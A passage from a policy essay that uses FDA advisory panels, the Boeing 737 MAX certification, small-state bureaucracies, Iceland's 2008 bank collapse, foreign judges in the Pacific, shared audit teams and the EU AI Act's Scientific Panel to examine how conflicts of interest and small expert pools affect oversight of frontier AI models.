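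*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether these conflicts are related to members' votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. This is not very surprising, since drug companies pay for some of these speakers to travel to the meetings.

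The panel studies probably understate the danger from shares in AI companies. At the time of the 2006 article, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Of the members' consulting conflicts with a stated value, only about a fifth exceeded $10,000. The studies therefore cover experts with fairly small stakes, and are a better guide to an AI evaluator who did some paid consulting than to one who left a frontier developer holding a fortune in its shares.

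### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" confirmed that designs met the FAA's requirements while Boeing paid their salaries.

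Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames bad technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

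According to the aviation news site AirInsight, the committee found that the arrangement created "inherent conflicts of interest". It documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA important information. In 2016, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

Another case involved an alert that tells pilots when two of the aircraft's sensors disagree. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, and decided to wait nearly three years to fix it. A representative acting for the FAA agreed to the delay, according to the committee's letter *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*. Boeing did not tell its customers, pilots or the FAA itself until after the first crash. The FAA's acting head later wrote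 that the alert had not been necessary to meet the agency's safety requirements.

More candid representatives would not have solved everything, because FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, but regulators from several countries had reached similar conclusions in the 2019 Joint Authorities Technical Review. They found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and they heard that the Boeing engineers who acted for the agency faced undue pressure. They did not object to delegation itself, as long as the regulator stays properly involved.

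Congress took much the same view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts for it at companies that design aircraft, and those employees can talk to it directly. Supervisors at makers of large airliners break the law if they interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA can't delegate its checks on a critical new design feature of a large airliner until it has verified the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

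An AI institute that borrowed a developer's engineers to test the developer's own model would need similar powers, as well as staff of its own who understood the model well enough to question those engineers. It would probably have to supervise them more closely than the FAA does, because aviation has detailed technical standards built up over decades. An engineer judging whether an AI model is safe has far more room for interpretation, so her employer's preferences can influence her judgment more.

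### Twenty experts and twelve conflicts

Suppose 20 people are competent to review a model and 12 of them have a conflict of interest. A regulator could choose 1,140 different panels of three, but only 56 of those would have no member with a conflict. A panel chosen at random would therefore have about a 5% chance of being free of conflicts.

| Members with a conflict | Possible panels | Share of all panels |
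|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 4.9% |
| One | 336 | 29.5% |
| Two | 528 | 46.3% |
| Three | 220 | 19.3% |

About two-thirds of random panels would have a conflicted majority. Nobody has to pack the panel for this to happen.

Strict exclusion leaves eight people, enough for two panels at a time with two people to spare. But those eight may lack a skill the review needs. If only two of the 20 know biosecurity, and conflicts fall at random, there is a 35% chance that both have a conflict. The real chance may be higher, since developers are keenest to hire people with rare knowledge. The FDA's missing cardiologist is an example of this problem.

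The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Suppose each of the 12 people is tied to only one developer, with four tied to each of three developers. If the regulator excludes only those tied to the developer under review, 16 people remain and 49% of random panels are free of conflicts. This small change in the rule greatly increases the share of conflict-free panels, but it admits reviewers who hold shares in a competitor. They could profit from a harsh report, or from a lenient one that set an easy precedent for the competitor's next model.

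The voting rule also matters. If a majority decides, one conflicted reviewer settles the outcome whenever the other two disagree. If all three must approve, a reviewer who leans towards approval can't get a model released over another reviewer's objection, but she can still stop a release if she finds a fault the others missed. A regulator that has to accept a conflicted expert should therefore prefer unanimity, at least when the conflict favours release, although she might still persuade the other two to approve.

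### Selling shares, stepping aside and disclosing

Divestment, or selling the stake, keeps the expert available but can be expensive, as it was for Ian Hogarth of Britain's AI Security Institute. He sold his shares in Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026, according to The Star. Hogarth said he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

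Few people would give up that much for a government job, and fewer still for a review that lasts a few weeks. Former employees may also have trouble selling their shares at short notice because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many frontier developers are private companies. Many people also own a little of AI companies through index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of firms. Treating that like a direct stake would be excessive, but nobody has yet settled which holdings AI auditors should be allowed to keep.

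Selling shares also leaves a former employee's personal and intellectual ties to the company in place.

Recusal, or standing aside from a particular decision, is less of a burden on the expert. It works well when she has ties to only one of several developers, since she can still review the others, but badly when she is the only specialist. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid panels between 2018 and 2025 and counted 496 invitations to members and 15 recusals (*FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026). So recusal need not empty a panel, at least when the regulator can invite about 29 people to each meeting.

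Outsiders often can't tell why an expert stood aside. The transcripts examined in the 2006 article gave a reason for only four of 22 recusals. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, has argued that the FDA should publish the reasons (CSPI, 2024). Publishing them would let outsiders check whether an agency treats similar ties alike. It would also reveal private financial details of people who never took part, so it might be enough to publish the type of tie without the amount.

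Disclosure is the easiest remedy because nobody has to leave or sell anything, but it doesn't remove the bias. In January 2002 the FDA introduced draft rules that required more detail about advisory committee members' conflicts at meetings on specific products. Members' ties became much clearer, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The rules did not require disclosures to name a competitor with which a member had ties, and the share of conflicts disclosed with that name fell from 54% to 1%, apparently because people had started treating the minimum as the norm.

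Disclosure may even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A panel of experts who can check one another's reasoning should be less vulnerable than the estimators were. But a minister who reads a disclosure at the top of a technical report is much like them, because she knows that the adviser has a stake but not how far to correct for it.

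### Waivers and the reasons for them

At the FDA, advisory committee members report their financial interests before each meeting. If staff find a conflict, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver that lets the member take part. For most outside members, the legal test for a waiver is whether the agency's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) commits the agency to publishing each waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting, with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it.

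The opioid panels needed only one waiver in those 17 meetings. In January 2025 a member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competitors of the company under review. The FDA judged that the panel needed the member's expertise and that the stake, less than 5% of the member's investments outside property, was too small to matter. Outsiders may disagree with that judgment, but they can see the facts behind it. The cancer-drug panel received 24 waivers over roughly the same period, perhaps because specialists in new cancer treatments are harder to find without ties.

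Waivers can also damage trust when an agency needs too many. According to a National Academies study of the FDA's panels, the definition of a financial conflict had become so broad that it covered virtually every member. The agency had to consider waivers for almost every meeting, which made the system look compromised. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. An AI institute that counted every conference fee as a conflict would have the same problem, and its waivers for serious conflicts would be hard to spot among the trivial ones.

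The FDA's published reasons are incomplete too. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it decides what counts as a financial conflict. It had not replaced that guidance by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress ordered a new version. The FDA also grants a separate permission when a member's relationships only make them look partial. It granted 123 of these permissions between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, and officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally prevent them from disclosing them.

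Some ties are never made public. The drug review panels include patients and consumers as well as scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022 had at least one patient or consumer representative who was active in a group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group's funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Some AI advocacy groups and research non-profits also have corporate donors, so an institute that asked reviewers only about their own income would miss these ties.

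### Limited roles and the lead auditor

An agency can also let an expert with a conflict of interest do part of the job. The FDA's waiver form has a "non-voting" box, which allows a member to speak but not vote. The FDA can invite a specialist as a guest speaker without a formal waiver, as long as the speaker acknowledges any interests at the meeting.

An expert who loses her vote can still influence the decision. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that a member's main impact is their "contribution to the discussion". If that is right, a conflicted expert who explains the evidence to the other members may matter more than one who votes silently. The restriction needs to cover which questions she answers as well as whether she votes.

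Brundage and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for AI. The lead auditor, who is responsible for the audit's scope and conclusions, should own no direct equity in the company under review and disclose any indirect conflicts. Anyone else on the team may own shares but must disclose them. A developer's recent employees would normally have to wait before auditing it. If a long wait would exclude too many people, these former employees could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, but not as lead auditors. The auditors would have to justify such exceptions and disclose them prominently. The proposal also includes public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts.

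Requiring only the lead of each panel to be free of conflicts makes much better use of a small pool. Excluding everyone with a conflict left eight of the 20 experts, enough for two panels of three. Under this rule, the same 20 people can staff six panels at once, with eight candidates for the six lead positions. If panels were chosen at random, about 81% would include someone eligible to lead, while only 5% would have no members with conflicts.

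Giving a conflicted expert a narrow task also limits the harm they can do. For example, a former employee might show the team how the developer's monitoring system works, while others decide which attacks to try on it and whether the results are acceptable. She could still mislead them about the system, but she couldn't drop a worrying test from the plan.

The lead auditor might lend only its name while the subcontractor does all the work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but don't consider it decisive, because an auditor could do this whatever the rules on conflicts of interest. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

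The reply is only partly convincing. Fronts are possible under any rule, but this rule makes them more likely when the people who know the most can't lead. A lead may also become a front without intending to, because she can't follow the subcontractor's work and is too busy or embarrassed to admit it. Having to sign gives her a reason to be careful, but she may still not understand how the model works.

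A regulator could test for this by interviewing the lead auditor without the subcontractor present. She should be able to explain why the team chose its tests, which results surprised her and what would have led her to reject the model. Someone without ties to the developer should also rerun a few of the subcontractor's most important tests, including some that found nothing wrong.

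## How small states are governed when officials know one another

Small states have long had too few specialists to carry out their public duties. A country of 400,000 people needs a central bank, a food inspectorate and an aviation authority, much as a country of 40 million does, but has a hundredth of the people to staff them. Its officials often regulate old classmates and relatives, so their experience is useful evidence of how oversight works in a small community.

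The people who test frontier AI models probably form a small society, in which the same few people deal with each other in many roles, even though many of them live in the United States. *Small States and Bureaucracy* (Randma-Liiv, 2002) uses the anthropologist Burton Benedict's distinction between a small society and a small state, which has few people or little land. Benedict didn't count Luxembourg as a small society because it is so closely tied to its neighbours. Small societies also exist inside large states, for example in closed labour markets.

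### One official, several jobs

Randma-Liiv, an Estonian scholar of public administration, starts by observing that a small state needs most of the same kinds of specialist as a large one but fewer of each, and may not have enough work to keep a specialist busy full time. It therefore combines jobs. A senior ministry official might also act as clerk when the High Court sits, or help run a public utility. Small states also tend to add inspection to someone's other duties, where large states often have separate inspectors. Officials with several duties usually give priority to the one they trained for, so the inspections may suffer.

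Combining jobs also makes it likely that someone will end up checking their own work. If a manager randomly assigns five tasks, and a check on each, among 40 staff, there is an 88% chance that nobody checks their own work. With four staff, the chance is 24%. A sensible manager would do better than random assignment, but only if more than one person understands each task.

Randma-Liiv also writes that officials shape the jobs they hold. When a ministry creates a post for a rare specialist, it may have nobody who knows enough to write the job description, so it recruits on vague criteria and lets the new official decide what the job is. The ministry may then have to reorganise if she leaves. While she is there, nobody around her can tell whether she is good at the job. Randma-Liiv cites several researchers who found that some specialists got away with poor work for this reason.

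Personal ties make criticism harder. David Lowenthal, whose work Randma-Liiv draws on, used the term "managed intimacy" for the habit of getting along with people one will know for life. People in small states learn to hide their hostility and avoid disputes. A manager who gives a subordinate a bad appraisal will keep seeing that person at work and socially, and appraisals in small states tend to be too generous.

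Officials also coordinate informally. Jugl, a political scientist at Bocconi University, describes how they phone the colleague or politician responsible, which is quicker than going through the hierarchy but makes it less clear who is accountable. Trust can save money by replacing some formal monitoring, but it can also leave nobody monitoring. Randma-Liiv adds that officials who settle things in conversation may never record what they decided or why, so an outsider has nothing to review.

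Some small states try to compensate with strict rules. According to studies that Randma-Liiv cites, their ministries often write very detailed recruitment procedures and follow them more rigidly than ministries in larger countries do. But applying rules is harder than writing them. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2024* (2024) lists Estonia's regulation of conflicts of interest among the country's greatest strengths, but lists the implementation of those rules among the areas to improve.

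Randma-Liiv mostly combined other people's studies, many of them from small Commonwealth countries in the 1980s. She notes that nobody had tested the common claim that ministers in small states are easier to reach. Later researchers have asked people about it directly.

### Interviews in Malta, Samoa and Suriname

Scholars often assume that small governments are more open, because citizens can see what officials are doing. Jugl, Veenendaal and colleagues (2024) examined this in *How does population size influence administrative performance?* through 71 interviews in Malta, Samoa and Suriname, mostly with public officials. The three countries differ greatly in wealth, culture and political system, but each has fewer than 700,000 people, so small size is a plausible cause of any problem they share.

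Some of the evidence supports the hopeful view. A Samoan minister said he stayed away from corruption because "you can never hide in this country", where everybody knows everybody and the disgrace would last forever. A reputation that everyone can see is an inexpensive form of oversight because there are no inspectors to pay.

But the same closeness lets people ask officials for favours. A minister in Malta said that removing two parking spaces could bring a call from another minister, whose voters lived on the street. In Suriname, some members of parliament also work for the ministries whose budgets they are supposed to check. Interviewees in Malta and Suriname said that governing parties filled public posts with their supporters. Jugl and colleagues conclude that smallness makes such patronage more likely and leaves fewer checks on the people at the top.

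Visibility therefore helps curb wrongdoing only if the people who see it are willing and able to act. Samoan politicians said most voters took little interest in a scandal involving a former deputy prime minister, even though newspapers covered it widely. In Malta, a journalist said many voters supported corruption because they believed they benefited from it.

The interviews are good evidence of how patronage works, but weaker evidence of how much of it a state's small size causes. Jugl and colleagues accept that patronage exists in large states too, but they interviewed nobody in one. Malta's two-party rivalry and Suriname's ethnic politics also cause some of the patronage in those countries.

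### Does size affect performance?

*Country Size and Public Administration* (Jugl, 2022) criticises earlier work on small states for not comparing them with larger ones, which is necessary to find out whether small states perform worse. Jugl expected medium-sized countries to do best. Very small administrations can't specialise much, and very large ones become slow and expensive to manage. A medium-sized one can have enough specialists while its officials still know whom to phone.

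Jugl tested this in an article, *Finding the Golden Mean* (2018), and again in the book, which covers countries from Seychelles to China. She measured size by population. Her main measure of performance was an index called Government Effectiveness, which the World Bank compiles from surveys and expert ratings. The simplest way to look for a best size is to fit a curve of this form:

performance = a + b × size + c × size²

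Here a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. If b is positive and c is negative, performance rises with size, peaks where size equals −b/(2c), and then falls.

Populations change slowly, so watching one country for a decade or two reveals little about the effect of size. Jugl therefore relied on differences between countries, which her statistical model separated from changes within each one. She held constant some of the other ways in which countries differ. She also checked her results with an instrumental variable, which is something that influences population but should affect performance only through population. She found that medium-sized states performed best, with performance falling off in both smaller and larger states, and that this pattern was clearest among democracies.

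This is a tendency among otherwise similar countries, and Jugl doesn't claim that size is the most important influence. National income explains much of the variation, so a rich small state can easily outperform a poor medium-sized one. A fitted curve of this kind also has to turn down eventually, even if performance only levels off, so researchers need further checks to show that the largest countries do worse. Jugl and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Andrew Rose that found no relation between size and a large number of public service outcomes.

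The indexes also have problems. Saarniit notes that studies of size and corruption contradict one another, and that critics blame some of the results on indexes that include only the small states that interest foreigners. An index of perceptions can also miss trouble that nobody has noticed yet. Iceland ranked as the cleanest country on Transparency International's corruption index for many years before its three main banks collapsed in October 2008.

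The biggest limitation of Jugl's curve for AI institutes is that population only roughly indicates how many experts are available. The United States has more than 300 million people, but its government's AI testing centre is much smaller than Britain's. The curve can't be used to decide whether an institute should employ 30 people or 300.

### Iceland's bank supervisor before the crash

When its banks collapsed in 2008, Iceland had about 300,000 people and one main banking supervisor, the Financial Supervisory Authority (FME). Parliament then appointed a Special Investigation Commission made up of a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and a Yale lecturer. It reported in April 2010.

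The Special Investigation Commission's chapter *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010) blames the collapse mainly on how fast the banks grew. Around 2000, the three big banks, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, mainly served Icelanders, and their assets were worth just over one year of the country's economic output. The government finished privatising the state-run banks in 2003. The big three then borrowed heavily abroad and bought foreign banks. Their assets rose from 1,451 billion krónur at the end of 2003 to 11,354 billion at the end of 2007, when they equalled nine years of output. The banks' largest owners were also among their biggest borrowers.

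The FME grew much more slowly. It admitted in its *Annual Report 2009* (2010) that it had neither the staff nor the money to keep up. Between 2000 and 2008 the assets of the firms it supervised increased by 554%, while its staff roughly doubled, so each employee had more than three times as much to watch. Staff turnover reached 25% in 2005. The banks were hiring and were an obvious next employer for people who had learned how supervision worked, though the turnover figure doesn't show how many went to them. The FME had 66 employees in mid-2008, and about a third of them appear to have been temporary or summer staff. It had only one actuary, and Randma-Liiv warns that no colleague can judge the work of such a lone specialist.

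A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the failure, because some useful measures would have needed few people. The commission argued that the FME could have required the banks to hold more capital because they were doing more investment banking, which is usually riskier. More capital would have helped them absorb losses and slowed their lending. The authorities could also have made banks set aside more money against bad loans whenever lending grew quickly, as Spain did.

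The central bank made the FME's tests less useful. As the banks' foreign business grew, a fall in the króna would have done more damage to their capital ratios, which compare their capital with what they have lent and invested. The central bank let them hold extra foreign assets to offset this, instead of enforcing its limits on foreign currency. The banks then kept passing the FME's stress tests, which included a weaker króna, without having to raise more capital. One of the central bank's governors also sat on the FME's board until October 2008.

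In early 2006 two foreign banks, Merrill Lynch and Danske Bank, published critical reports on Iceland's banks, and many people warned that the central bank was too small to rescue them. The Icelandic banks kept growing, and by the end of 2007 their foreign deposits were eight times the central bank's foreign currency reserves.

Some of what went wrong looks like the small-state pattern. The head of the central bank, David Oddsson, was a former prime minister. According to The Independent, the judge who chaired the commission said that Oddsson and the then prime minister, Geir Haarde, had hidden information from the relevant ministers in the spring of 2008. The commission also sharply criticised the FME's former head. But supervisors in much larger countries failed to prevent banking crises in 2008 too, so smallness is only part of the explanation. Inexperience also mattered, because Iceland's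 supervisors had never overseen banks of this size through a downturn. Most countries with large international banks had built them up more slowly, which gave their supervisors time to learn.

After the crash the FME got a new board and a new director general. It set up a forensic accounting unit, put more emphasis on inspecting firms in person and favoured applicants with relevant experience. It required the three new banks to hold capital of at least 16%, above the legal minimum. By the end of June 2009 it had 22 lawyers, up from 11 a year earlier. Its total staff had reached almost 100 by the time of its next report, double the number at the start of 2008 according to FME (2011). So Iceland could find the people, at least once the banks had stopped competing for them. A supervisor that can pay enough and recruit early enough may not need to wait for universities to train more specialists.

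In January 2020 Iceland merged its financial supervisor, the FME, into the central bank, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Supervision* (2021). The merger brings scarce experts together and should stop one institution from accidentally undermining the other's tests, but it also leaves fewer chances for one to challenge the other.

### The Faroe Islands during the pandemic

The Faroe Islands, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 50,000 people, did much better in a different kind of emergency, the Covid-19 pandemic. *Public administration and crisis governance in small states* (Sarapuu and Jugl, 2024) summarises Rógvi Olavson's research on the islands' response. Their health service was less specialised than those of other Nordic countries. But the islands had laboratories that tested salmon for a fish virus, and officials quickly expanded these to test people.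 The government relied mainly on advice instead of legal restrictions, and most people followed it. The islands stayed fairly open and had no Covid deaths for almost a year.

Several of the features that Randma-Liiv describes helped here. Officials could adapt a laboratory to a new purpose without a long argument about whose job it was, and people trusted one another enough to follow advice. One drawback was that some islanders reported their neighbours for misbehaving. Isolation must have helped too, and one success can't show that small governments generally handle crises well.

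The difference between the Faroes and Iceland probably has a lot to do with what officials needed from other people. In the Faroes, the government, the laboratories and most of the public wanted the same outcome. In Iceland, the FME had to restrain wealthy companies that wanted to keep growing. An official who knows everyone can get help more easily, but can also find it harder to refuse someone.

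Olavson asks whether a very small society needs extensive preparations if it can learn and adapt quickly. For AI, the answer depends on the danger. An institute can improvise a new test when a model gives bad medical advice, as long as someone notices in time, but improvising would be a poor plan for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### How far AI resembles a small state

AI oversight most resembles small-state government in the jobs people hold. Jade Leung holds a senior post at Britain's AI Security Institute and also advises the government on AI, a combination that would be unremarkable in Malta. A safety institute with only one person who can run a biosecurity test has the same problem as the FME with its actuary. Managed intimacy probably applies to AI oversight too, since evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for their next job.

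The loss of staff to regulated companies is likely to be worse in AI. Frontier developers pay far more than the institutes and can hire from institutes worldwide. The FME lost a quarter of its staff in 2005. An AI institute that lost a quarter of its testers in a year could lose the only people who know how its tests work.

AI researchers, however, have weaker ties to one another than officials in small states do, because most chose their field as adults and few are related. A Samoan official who falls out with his cousins will still see them at family ceremonies, but an evaluator who falls out with a developer can move to another city or another branch of computing. Evaluators should therefore find it somewhat easier to criticise than these officials do, provided they don't depend on the developers for their next job.

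Secrecy removes one of the main advantages of smallness. The Samoan minister expected his neighbours to find out what he did, but confidentiality agreements can stop people inside an AI company from telling outsiders about a bad test result. Even Iceland's banks were easier to watch, because they published accounts that showed foreign analysts how fast they were growing. No comparable accounts exist for a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators who know one another well may still know little about each other's findings.

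AI also changes faster than banking. Iceland's banks took four years to grow almost eightfold, and the skills needed to supervise them stayed much the same. A frontier developer can release several models in that time, and each may have abilities that require a new kind of specialist. Doubling the staff would have helped the FME a good deal, but it would help an AI institute less if all the recruits specialized in the risks of earlier models.

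Most of what officials in small states regulate lies within their own borders, whereas frontier developers sell their models worldwide. Iceland's banks are a closer comparison, since they took more deposits from foreigners than the Icelandic state could guarantee. But the FME, Iceland's financial regulator, had legal power over banks based in Iceland. Most governments have no frontier developer in their country and can't demand to see a model before it reaches their citizens.

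AI institutes also have less outside help available than small states do. In November 2008 the Icelandic government hired a Finnish banking expert, Kaarlo Jännäri, to assess its system of supervision, and it later took on other foreign advisers. Iceland was short of experts in banking supervision, but other countries had them. An AI institute that looks abroad for a reviewer will often find someone who used to work for one of the same few companies.

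## Sharing and borrowing qualified people across borders

A government that can't find a qualified reviewer at home, or can find only people with ties to the organisation under review, can look abroad. It can hire an individual from another country, such as a judge, pool staff with countries that are short of the same people, or hand the job to a regional body. All of these make the official who decides less exposed to pressure from old classmates and relatives. But whoever appoints and pays that official, and can usually dismiss them, can also put pressure on them.

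### Foreign judges on short contracts

In nine Commonwealth states in the Pacific, more than three-quarters of the judges who have served since 2000 were foreigners. Dziedzic explains in *When Judging Meets Development* that the usual reason is a shortage of qualified citizens willing to take the job. The foreign judges come from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Sri Lanka, parts of Africa and elsewhere in the Pacific.

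Host governments pay some foreign judges on the same scale as local judges. Development agencies pay others, often far more than a local colleague earns. Many foreign judges work on short renewable contracts, which Dziedzic calls a "classic red flag", because a judge who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Some had to leave when a donor stopped funding them, sometimes without explanation. Judges who fly in only occasionally have little chance to learn how the country's law works in practice.

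In May 2022 the government of Kiribati suspended David Lambourne, an Australian on the High Court. It accused him of deliberately withholding judgment in a case it had brought, partly because his wife had just become leader of the opposition. A month later it suspended the chief justice, Bill Hastings, on the day he was due to hear Lambourne's challenge, according to *Kiribati* (2022), a statement from the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute. In August the government tried to deport Lambourne despite a court order, but the airline refused to carry him against his will. Three retired New Zealand judges on the Court of Appeal quashed the deportation orders, and the government suspended those judges too. The New Zealand Law Society (2022) pointed out that this left Kiribati with no sitting judges.

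The dispute was partly about whether Lambourne's 2018 appointment was for a fixed three years, as the president said, or for life, as Lambourne said. The government removed him in April 2024 and was still withholding his salary a year later, according to RNZ's *David Lambourne saga in Kiribati heading back to court* (2025). In May 2025 new appeal judges allowed him to pursue his challenge, but they also held that the government had validly set up the tribunal that investigated him. The accusations against the three suspended appeal judges remain unresolved. RNZ reported in May 2025 that a tribunal had been investigating them for three years without a published result, but RNZ (2025) reported in August that the government had never set one up.

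Hiring a judge from abroad did not keep local ties out of the court, since Lambourne's wife led the opposition. The government may have had a fair point about this tie, but it suspended the judges who ruled on the matter, so nobody independent was left to decide whether it did. A small AI institute could remove a foreign evaluator on a one-year contract much more quietly, by not renewing it.

Dziedzic recommends giving foreign judges longer terms guaranteed by law, publicly stating the reason for each appointment, and setting up formal links between courts. Since 2004 New Zealand's District Court has lent Vanuatu a succession of judges for two to three years each. Australia's Federal Court has had a similar arrangement with Papua New Guinea since 2011. A judge on loan has a job to go home to, so she has less to lose by annoying the host government. AI institutes could lend testers in the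 same way. A tester on loan from the British institute would have a post to return to, so she would have less need to seek a job at the developer she had just reviewed.

Borrowing can also be temporary. Local judges are now the majority on the superior trial courts of Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. In June 2026 a former chief justice of Papua New Guinea, Gibuma Gibbs Salika, joined Nauru's Court of Appeal (Tawanakoro 2026, *Former PNG chief justice joins Nauru Court of Appeal*).

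### One audit team for several islands

Kiribati has done better at sharing auditors. In 2009 its national audit office and Tuvalu's both had large backlogs, mainly because they had too few staff, according to INTOSAI Journal's *The Cooperation’s Work to Unite Donors, SAIs Leads to Success*. When audits run years late, government misspending can go unnoticed for years.

The Pacific Association of Supreme Audit Institutions (PASAI) works with 29 public audit offices, 20 of them in developing Pacific island countries, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. It designed a scheme for its smallest members in which Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu formed a shared team to audit one another's public accounts. PASAI lists Solomon Islands as a member too. Because the auditors belonged to their national offices, no government could dismiss an auditor from another country, and each auditor-general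 remained responsible for the finished audit in their own country.

The scheme seems to have worked. INTOSAI-Donor Cooperation's *Closing the Accountability Gap* (2017) describes timely audits up to the 2015 accounts and more competent staff. Tuvalu's auditor-general credited the scheme with increasing clients' trust in his office's reports. PASAI (2017) adds that Nauru and Solomon Islands completed audits of their whole government accounts, and that Tuvalu passed a law to make its audit office more independent. The Asian Development Bank's *Technical Assistance Report* says the wider project trained 101 staff from 17 Pacific audit offices. All of this evidence comes from the organisers and their backers, who had good reason to stress the successes, though claims about finished audits are harder to exaggerate than claims about auditors' confidence.

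The results depended on donor funding, which is the arrangement's weak point. In its 2013–14 report, PASAI called continued funding vital to its own survival and that of its members. If the donors left, the islands would keep their trained auditors but might struggle to pay for their travel around the Pacific.

Pooling qualified people should save more work in AI oversight than in auditing. Tuvalu and Nauru have different accounts, so a shared team has to audit each country separately. A frontier model is largely the same everywhere, so one good test could serve every country.

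### Handing over the supervision of banks

The countries that use the euro went further and gave up direct supervision of their biggest banks. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised more than 100 of them, normally including the three most significant in each country, however small the country. A team of ECB staff and national supervisors oversees each bank, which preserves some local knowledge, and the head of the team usually comes from another country. The banks pay an annual fee for this. EU governments appoint the chair of the supervisory board for a single five-year term, with the European Parliament's approval, and can't remove the chair merely for making an unpopular decision. A finance minister in a small state therefore has much less influence over whoever supervises the country's largest bank.

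The ECB supervised the finances of ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, but national governments had kept the job of checking banks for money laundering, so that fell to Latvia's own regulator. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of institutionalised money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority. A regional AI supervisor could leave a similar gap if it examined the models while national officials examined the products that companies build on them.

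### Foreign advice and responsibility for the decision

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards for its member states. Its general safety requirements, known as GSR Part 1, let a nuclear regulator obtain outside technical advice. But the regulator remains responsible for the decision and must keep enough competence of its own to judge the advice.

A regulator's advisers should be free of conflicts of interest. If the regulator can't find such advisers at home, the IAEA expects it to look in other countries or in international organisations. If the only available advice comes from an organisation with a possible conflict, the regulator has to monitor how it gets the advice and check the advice for signs of that conflict.

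This order suits AI fairly well, because under it a regulator should look abroad before settling for a local expert with a conflict of interest. The requirement for competence at home is harder to meet. A small country could hire an excellent foreign team to test a model and still have nobody who understood the team's report. Its minister would then be legally responsible for a decision the foreign team had in effect made.

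### The European Union's 60 experts

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel that advises its AI Office and national authorities, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed more than eight months earlier, in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

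Members serve two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew. Each of the 27 EU countries has between one and three nationals on the panel. Malta, for example, has one and Germany has three. The Commission's published list includes 11 people from outside the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum. Most members work in universities.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The explicit bar doesn't mention shares or former jobs, so officials have to decide whether those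 matter when they read the declarations. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

The panel has less protection from the Commission, which appoints the members and can dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The Commission also provides the secretariat and appoints the chair, after the members recommend someone from the panel. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who spends weeks preparing an unrequested warning isn't paid for that work.

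Most of what the panel can do also depends on the AI Office's agreement:

| Action | Who has to support it | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Help a national authority | The authority must show that the help is necessary and proportionate | Refuse, with reasons |
| Obtain information from a developer | The member leading the task and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60) | Refuse, with reasons |
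| Issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model's risks | A majority of the panel (31 of 60) | Close the alert without acting |

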